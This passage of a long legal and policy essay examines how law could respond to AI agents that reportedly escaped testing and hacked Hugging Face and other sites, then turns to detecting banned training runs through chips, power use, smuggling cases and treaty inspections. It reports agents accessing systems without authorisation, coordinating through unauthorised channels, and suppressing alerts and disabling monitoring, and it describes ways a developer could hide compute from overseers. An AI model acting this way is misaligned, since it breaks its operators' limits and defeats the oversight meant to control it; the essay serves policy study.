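Both companies are American, so federal prosecutors could subpoena OpenAI's records, get a search warrant and interview the staff without asking another government for help. Custody is hardly a problem either, since a company with offices in San Francisco can't quickly move out of reach of American courts, and prosecutors don't need to arrest a company to put it on trial.

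Borders still matter for some of the other victims. OpenAI's agents also took data from Australian government websites, and Australian police would need American help to collect evidence from OpenAI. But Australia and the United States have an agreement for direct access to electronic evidence, and neither government is shielding the developer.

### Whose intent?

The mental element is the obstacle in this case, because OpenAI maintains that the agents took actions "that no human directed". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes three lawyers who reach different conclusions about what follows from this.

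Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not base a charge on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it now stands. The case of Robert Morris supports his view. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended his program to enter computers he had no right to use, even though he had not intended the damage. The current statute's provision on reckless damage similarly requires intentional unauthorized access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

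Bailey also doubts that amending the statute would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. This argument is less convincing, because Congress could make it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access with any program, without mentioning AI.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September to imagine the reports on the incident with "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent". He said the result would read like an indictment that contained "the defendant's own confession of guilt". The comparison works well for the conduct. It also works up to a point for knowledge, since OpenAI's published extracts from the agents' reasoning include the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized", which would help a prosecutor if it appeared in an employee's email. If employees had done the hacking, company rules against it would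 not necessarily have protected OpenAI, because American courts have convicted companies of crimes that employees committed against instructions.

But an employee has a state of mind that a court can attribute to the company, and the law doesn't treat a program's output as one. Changing "agent" to "employee" therefore adds the mental state that the real case lacks. Ohm's argument is a good reason to think that the law has a gap, but it does little to show that OpenAI has committed a crime. He seems to accept this. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws.

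Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they would do such a thing, but that no company can say so after several incidents. However, knowing about a general risk differs from knowing that a particular break-in will happen.

OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Suppose, only for illustration, that it ran 100,000 tests in that period. Each test then carried a 0.08% risk, and an engineer who started one could honestly expect it to stay contained. But over the next 10,000 tests, the chance of at least one loss of control would be

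*1 − 0.9992¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%*

An executive who approved all 10,000 would be practically certain that something would go wrong. Criminal courts are usually reluctant to treat this statistical certainty as guilty knowledge. For example, a construction company that builds enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will die on one of them, but nobody calls that murder. Kajunju's argument is much stronger as proof of recklessness, which requires only awareness of a serious risk. It is also stronger for future incidents than for what happened in July, because OpenAI can't have known then about break-ins it discovered later.

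### The civil suits

A civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge, and sometimes a less culpable state of mind. On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws, and accused OpenAI of violating the state's hacking statute.

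LASST chose a legal claim that still requires proof of what people knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness normally means that someone believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, so overlooking a warning isn't enough. Even with the lower civil standard of proof, LASST may struggle to show that any employee did this.

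A California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability just by pointing out that the agents chose their own targets. But LASST still has to establish what OpenAI's people knew, and OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The group is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. If more agents broke out, OpenAI might rely on the word "knowingly" and argue that it had not known they would, although a judge who had heard about the earlier incidents would be less likely to believe it.

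OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI may also challenge LASST's right to sue. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST bases its standing on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the incident.

California, which has no such problem with standing, filed its own suit on 16 November. It argues that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or comfort. It also claims unfair competition, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone wanted the agents to break in. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

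The state wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of 80 losses of control, the total would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counts each of a million misled users, a number chosen only for illustration, the total would be $2.5 billion.

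OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Part of the reply is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it may hurt OpenAI in court because a problem that every major laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

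Both suits are at an early stage, and neither seems to have produced a ruling on liability yet.

### Inquiries, and a bill to extend the hacking law

Officials have announced several inquiries, none of them criminal. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand answers. One of them, Alabama's, issued a subpoena under consumer protection law three weeks later, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Senator Hawley began a Senate inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

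The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), and prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). A secret investigation remains possible, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has made one less likely by saying that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Prosecutors don't need to prove malice or have the victim's support, but they are usually reluctant to call a witness who thinks the defendant meant no harm.

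Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking statute itself. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives more detail about this AI Agent Accountability Act:

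- An operator would be liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking, if it knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack.

In the July case, OpenAI was both operator and developer, and the developer's rule would be much easier to use against it. OpenAI was running the tests to measure the agents' hacking ability, so it plainly knew they might have some. The trial would be about whether its precautions were reasonable.

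"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which most people accept as a basis for damages but which is a harsh basis for prison. Hawley had described the plan as covering reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by their customers. The operator's rule, as 葉 describes it, seems to require more than recklessness, because prosecutors would have to prove knowledge. Calling an agent reckless is also odd when the law doesn't recognise it as having a state of mind. Courts would probably need clearer wording before they sent anyone to prison.

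The bill has powerful opponents. President Trump prefers voluntary promises, and on 29 September AI executives signed a set that he called "morally binding". Several Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Like the proposed ban on superintelligence, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. It also couldn't apply to what happened in July, because American criminal laws can't punish conduct that predates them.

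### Recklessness, the company and its officers

The outcome of a prosecution would depend heavily on the mental element that Congress chose. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed and failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

| State of mind | What a prosecutor would have to prove about someone at OpenAI | Public evidence |
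| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Wanted the agents to enter outside systems | None |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain that they would | Weak |
| Recklessness | Was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and ran the tests anyway | Mixed |
| Negligence | Should have recognised the risk | Strong |
| None required | Nothing beyond the agents' conduct | OpenAI has admitted the conduct |

Recklessness is the natural choice for a serious crime, but the evidence for it is mixed because different people knew different things. One team saw an agent reach the internet in May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July security incident did not understand how far the agents had been working together through unauthorised channels. California accuses the company of having "ignored or missed" the signs. A prosecutor would have to say who ignored them and who missed them, because ignoring a warning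 may be reckless but missing one is at most negligent.

A court could get around the problem by adding up what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury do this in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals. If a court took the same approach to OpenAI, the company's knowledge in July would include everything the May team had seen. Other courts have been reluctant to find that a company had a guilty mind when no single employee did. Combining knowledge is especially hard to square with recklessness, because two teams that each have half the facts may never see the risk.

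British bribery law suggests another solution. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any director knew. Parliament or Congress could make a developer guilty if its AI agents break into someone's computer, unless it had taken reasonable precautions. Because the bribery offence depends on a person having committed a crime, the new offence would have to be written to depend on what the AI agent did.

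Such an offence suits fines better than prison, and fines fall partly on shareholders and staff who had no say. Murphy wants executives punished as well as companies, arguing that hacking is a crime, and has warned that executives could go to jail if their products do damage. An officer who read a memo about escaped agents and approved more tests with the same controls would be a reasonable defendant. It is much less clear whom to charge if the memo never reached anyone senior. Prosecutors might then pick the head of security, who often has the most written warnings in their files and the least power to stop a training run.

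Ohm would go further for civil claims. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents. He also suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking statute if an AI agent's attack causes them loss. Developers would then have to pay for some accidents they could not have prevented, without anyone facing prison for them.

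### Records and witnesses

Whatever mental element the offence requires, a prosecutor needs evidence of who knew what, and most of it is inside the company. OpenAI commissioned an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published 91 pages, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out late May, when staff first saw an agent reach the internet. The earlier events could matter more to the question of recklessness.

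American law already punishes people who destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, but a company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days has no such purpose. A bipartisan House bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The records would need to be out of the agents' reach as well as the company's, since OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

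Employees can explain things that logs don't show, such as whether a manager read a warning and decided to carry on. The 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to take no action against whistleblowers, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) recounts. Suppose 40 people know about a hidden incident, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

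*1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%*

If legal protection raised each person's chance to 2%, the figure would be 55%. This generously assumes that people decide independently, when in fact colleagues influence one another, but a modest increase in each person's willingness to report can make a secret much harder to keep. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for an engineer who expects to lose valuable shares or never work in the industry again. American securities regulators deal with this by paying informants 10–30% of the money they collect in large cases, and a similar reward could work for AI.

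### Punishment against disclosure

OpenAI's disclosures have already become evidence against it. LASST quotes the company's description of its tests. California lists the losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has cited the October report on disabled monitoring and a later research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other companies' lawyers will notice this and may advise them to publish less.

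So far the effect on OpenAI is hard to see in its publications, since it kept reporting problems after LASST sued. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling investigators. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI answered a September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Its behaviour may also be a poor guide to what other developers would do, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A developer whose agents broke in unnoticed would be more tempted to keep quiet.

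Criminal liability could leave investigators with a company's files but without testimony from the employees who could explain them. An American company can't withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it, but its employees can refuse to testify against themselves. Fear of prosecution could also discourage tests like OpenAI's, which it ran to learn what safeguards its models needed.

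A legislature could reduce the incentive to hide an incident by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. If a company that reports promptly pays a penalty *r*, and a company that stays silent has a probability *d* of discovery and then pays *c*, reporting is cheaper for a risk-neutral company when

*r < d · c, or c > r / d*

If the penalty for a reported incident is $20 million and the chance of discovery is 18%, as in the last example, the penalty for concealment must exceed about $110 million to make concealment more expensive than reporting. If the chance of discovery is 55%, about $36 million is enough. Whistleblower protection therefore reduces the concealment penalty needed by making discovery more likely.

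The calculation changes if an executive faces prison for the original incident, because that same executive may decide whether to report it. Reporting could save the company $50 million and still send its head of research to prison. This is a strong reason to make officers criminally liable mainly for hiding incidents or lying about them. There is a precedent in computer security. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a regulator's investigation and concealing a felony after hackers had stolen data about 57 million people. The government accused him only of covering up the theft, not of causing it, and he received three years' probation.

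An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI developers could protect a company that promptly reports that its agents have broken out, as long as it hadn't been reckless. The protection would have to shrink with each incident that resembled an earlier one, because otherwise a careless developer could keep filing reports without changing anything.

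## Finding a banned training run, at home and abroad

Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, a banned training run may have no victim to report it. Investigators would have to find it through the hardware it uses or the people who work on it.

Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), doubted that regulators could easily trace AI research. The main hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear plants and chemical factories, needed large sites, expensive equipment and on-site staff, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was responsible. AI research needs little visible infrastructure, he argued, and its contributors may live in different countries and never meet. On one day in April 2015, nine people changed the code of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, and two of their profiles gave no hint of where they lived. A company that disliked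 its country's rules could also move the work abroad.

Scherer added that if computing power became crucial to advanced AI, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build it for many years. This caveat now looks more important than the argument, because that is roughly what has happened with the largest general-purpose models.

### The hardware a large run needs

Writing AI code still takes only a laptop, but training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that this makes computing power easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy code or data, but a chip can only be in one place, and whoever has it can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. A few companies also dominate production. Only the Dutch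 company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of those chips.

The size of a training run gives a rough idea of the hardware behind it. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of peak speed. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs

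*10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips*

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 29,000 chips draw about 37 megawatts. With some allowance for cooling and networking, the total is roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes use together.

| Operations | H100 chips, for 100 days | Power | Where the threshold appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | California's SB 53; the 2024 Senate bill |
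| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | The EU's AI Act; the pause in S.5493 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | The draft treaty to postpone superintelligence |

These figures are only a guide. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains that most frontier training now seems to use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed and halves the number of chips needed. A developer willing to wait a year instead of 100 days would need about 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts, but a longer run gives investigators more time to find it.

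However, companies plan to train on a much larger scale than 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest run in late 2027 could use the computing power of about 2.5 million H100 chips, about 85 times the hardware in the first row of the table. A ban on only the very largest runs would be fairly easy to police, because a building that uses as much power as a city is very hard to hide.

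### What outsiders can see

Chip sales are a good place to start a search. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips, 5% of the total, would be enough for 34 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

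Satellites can find large groups of chips by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test of an automated classifier, which detected every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

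Epoch AI's database shows how much outsiders can learn about data centres from commercial satellite images, building permits and news reports. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, although the true share could be between 30% and 79%. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. But Amazon was not trying to hide the site, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts.

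A developer could try to hide its chips underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a large data centre on the seabed might escape notice once it was running, but that satellites would probably detect its construction or maintenance if somebody was watching the right ships and shipyards.

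Electricity records are another clue. AI chips draw power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. Bitcoin mines and cold stores also have steady demand, so the pattern produces false alarms. Suppose a test of electricity records flags a hidden training site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other customers. If there were one hidden site among 1,000 customers that each draw more than 10 megawatts, the test would also flag about ten innocent customers. Each flagged site would have about an 8% chance of being the right one, and inspectors could visit all 11 in a fortnight. If the hidden site were instead among a million customers that each draw around 0.4 megawatts, the test would flag about 10,000 innocent ones, and the chance would be less than 0.01%, which is too low to justify a search warrant in the United States.

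Investigators can detect a training run of 10²⁶ operations in several ways unless its developer works hard to hide it. A run of 10²⁴ is practically invisible from outside, so they would need an informant or a record of who bought the chips to find it.

### What the chips are computing

A data centre looks the same from the air whether its chips are training a banned model or answering users' questions. Sastry and colleagues point out that only the owner can report what the computers are doing, and that such reports would raise privacy concerns. Outsiders may not even know which company is using a data centre, because AI companies rent much of their computing power and often don't say where.

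A large legal data centre may therefore be a better place for a banned run than a secret bunker. The largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the figures there imply that it has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use 2.5% of that capacity for 100 days, or all of it for two and a half days, and nobody watching the building would see any difference.

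At home, a government can deal with this by making data centre owners keep records of every large job and who ordered it. Police could then seize the records with a warrant, and a false entry would be good evidence that someone knew the run was illegal. The site's engineers could also testify. For a known company, satellites are the least important tool, because the state already knows where the chips are and needs to find out what they were used for.

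### When a smaller run is enough

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed threshold goes out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slower rate, or a little over one year at the faster rate. To keep forbidding the same ability, a legislature would have to lower its threshold to match, and investigators who had been looking for a 40-megawatt site would be looking for a 0.4-megawatt one.

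Developers can also build on the abilities of existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one at much lower cost. It also notes that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is less than 10²⁴.

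A finished model can also do more if it works on each problem for longer or makes repeated attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that can try many times. None of the existing thresholds it reviews imposes a duty based on the computing a model uses after training.

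Developers could also split a run among many small sites, although Rahman finds that the cost rises sharply as the run gets larger.

A ban on dangerous AI is supposed to keep everyone below a certain level of ability. A hidden project with 290 chips will always be far behind a company with a million, but it only has to reach that level to defeat the ban. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Enforcing that restriction would raise Scherer's problem again, because police would be looking for a few people with a clever idea, who might need nothing more visible than a whiteboard. In the United States, the restriction would also face challenges on free-speech grounds.

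### The record on smuggled chips

Nobody has yet had to enforce a ban on training runs, so the closest evidence comes from American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Like a ban based on computing power, the controls depend on officials knowing where the chips go.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of them to China: company co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Steven Chang, and contractor Willy Sun. They allegedly sent servers with banned Nvidia chips through a company in South-East Asia (Fortune, 2026). Each faced three conspiracy counts, for violating export controls, smuggling, and defrauding the United States, according to CFO Dive, and police arrested Liaw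 and Sun the day the indictment became public. In August Fortune reported that the court had postponed Liaw's trial. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice.

Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 as a result of a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* describes falsified shipping papers and more than $50 million in transfers from China.

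The payments left a clear trail. Court documents that The Wire China examined show that a buyer wired Hsu's company $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these 2,400 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months. One smuggler's order would have been enough for a training run that S.5493 would pause.

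In another case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

Estimates of the whole trade are much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, enough for 22 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The lower figure is well supported, since indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, but the upper one depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

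Trade statistics also suggest a large gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' records of their trade often differ, but rarely by a factor of six. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify three likely routes for restricted chips, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

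Criminal charges seem to cover a far larger share of chip smuggling than of hacking, where about 0.3% of reported computer crimes lead to an arrest. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are worth about $26 billion. The three cases above involve about $3 billion, or 11% of that. The comparison is crude, because some shipments may fall outside the period and Liaw has not been convicted. Smugglers are probably easier to catch because they have to buy from a handful of suppliers, move heavy boxes through ports and pay by bank transfer, and several of them lived in the United States.

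But the charges came too late to stop anyone from using the chips. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the indictment. A developer could complete eight 100-day training runs in that time. Moreover, the defendants in these cases are sellers and middlemen, and convicting them does not bring back chips already in China.

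A domestic ban might work better than export controls, which try to cut one country off from a trade that is legal almost everywhere else. If every owner had to register every chip, a missing chip would itself be suspicious. But a hidden developer might be harder to catch than a smuggler, who risks exposure with each new shipment, because the developer could buy chips once and then avoid attention for years.

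### He Jiankui's announcement

Some researchers who break a ban announce what they did. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese ethical guidelines prohibited such experiments. He had listed the project in a public register of clinical trials, where a journalist found it shortly before the planned announcement. Several foreign scientists already knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, but none had made them public.

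In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues. China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo until 2021, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. The court could convict him without deciding how dangerous gene editing is, and an offence of training a model without a licence would work similarly.

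He Jiankui's case suggests that some violators may reveal themselves, because a scientist who wants fame has to publish and a company that wants customers has to release a product. If a developer with 300 registered chips released a model as good as those from companies with 300,000, the authorities would have an obvious reason to inspect that developer. But He Jiankui was caught only after the twins' birth, and a developer might similarly reveal a banned model only after others had copied it. A developer who wanted to use a model privately, to trade shares or break into networks, would have no reason to reveal it.

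He also worked in a country whose government wanted to punish him, but that government would be unlikely to prosecute scientists for a project it had ordered.

### Projects that a state runs or protects

A government can detect a banned training run in another country and still be unable to arrest anyone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, an estimate based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment. The data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. If the United States made a training run of that size a crime anywhere in the world, American prosecutors would already know the building and the owner of the chips, but Chinese police would not arrest Huawei's engineers for something legal in China. The chance of taking the engineers into custody would be close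 to zero, as it is for hackers who work for their own government.

Military projects are harder to detect. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes, and that some might stockpile chips if they expected a ban. Other governments would then have trouble telling a state that is only protecting ordinary military secrets from one that is hiding a banned training run.

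Secret projects need scientists, and Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the most capable AI. If a government hired dozens of them at once, their colleagues might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were building an atomic bomb because their leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Such clues will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

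Criminal law still has a limited use against a foreign state's project, because it can punish suppliers who live in countries that enforce the ban, as in the chip cases. This makes hardware slower and more expensive to get. To change the state's own behaviour, other governments would need different tools. Barnett mentions diplomatic and economic pressure and the threat of force, and thinks these might be enough if only a few states refused to comply.

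### What a treaty could add

A treaty could give inspectors a right that no foreign detective has, to enter a data centre and check what its chips are doing. It could also require every member to outlaw the same conduct, which would satisfy dual criminality for private offenders. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals and sorted their methods into three tasks:

| Task | Main methods | Weak point |
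| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch registered sites | Inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, repeating declared computations | A state may find ways to deceive the equipment |
| Follow new chips | Tracking from the factory to a registered site | Theft on the way; new factories outside the system |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, power records, informants, inspections of suspicious sites | Small sites and military sites |

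Inspectors could be quite effective at registered sites. Suppose a company runs a banned project on 2.5% of its chips, as in the Colossus 2 example, and declares that those chips were doing something else. The inspectors choose 100 small pieces of the site's computing at random and repeat each one to see whether they get the declared result. The chance that they pick at least one piece of the banned run is

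*1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%*

This assumes that the company has kept the necessary data and that repeating a computation always exposes a lie. If both assumptions hold, inspectors could catch most large-scale cheating by examining only a tiny fraction of the site's work, and the company could protect its trade secrets in the rest.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden chips the weakest part of the system, especially if the training threshold falls. The draft treaty to postpone superintelligence would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a scale that satellites are very unlikely to detect. The treaty tries to compensate by monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limit makes sense for a single site. But it also requires tracking equipment small enough to fit in a large cupboard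 in every member country.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, acknowledge that spreading training over many small sites would make inspections less useful, but they expect informants and careful records of who has held each chip to remain effective. They also propose design checks like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear facilities, which could confirm that a data centre has no hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

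Most of these verification methods are untested. No treaty of this kind exists, and no inspectors have used the methods on a government that was seriously trying to deceive them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that many methods require extensive access to data centres, and that some may need new chips or changes to existing ones. If governments needed a system soon, they would have to rely mainly on simpler methods. The paper also recommends building AI data centres away from military bases, so that a country can admit inspectors without revealing its other secrets.

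The technical proposals also don't cover what happens after inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Governments could impose sanctions without proof beyond reasonable doubt, but they would still have to agree that the evidence was good enough. The accused state would probably blame a faulty sensor or a rogue company.

Switching off the chips would not end the problem if the run had already finished. Barnett notes that a trained model can run on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it, and that the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. A copy fits on a portable drive that costs less than $100, so a state that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

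## Small developers, altered open-weight models and sellers of criminal AI tools

Several companies publish the weights of capable models, so nobody has to steal one from a secret project. Anyone can download such a model, train it further for a small fraction of the original cost, and post the result under a false name. This work doesn't require a building that a satellite could spot, and the developer may have no colleagues to report it.

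People who alter open-weight models for criminal use or sell criminal AI tools resemble ordinary cybercriminals more than OpenAI, because police have to start from a username and may never reach the person behind it. Unlike hackers, they leave no victim who could report the crime.

Publication also changes what deterrence has to achieve. A law that stops nine burglars in ten prevents most burglaries, but once one person has published a dangerous version of a model, everyone else can have it. Suppose 50 people could make such a version, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one does is

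*1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99%*

If a new law cut each person's yearly chance of publishing to 1%, criminologists would consider it a huge success, yet the chance that at least one person publishes would still be about 40% in the first year and 78% over three years. Deterrence is more useful against people who sell criminal tools or attack with them, because each person who gives up means one fewer seller or attacker.

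### A few months behind

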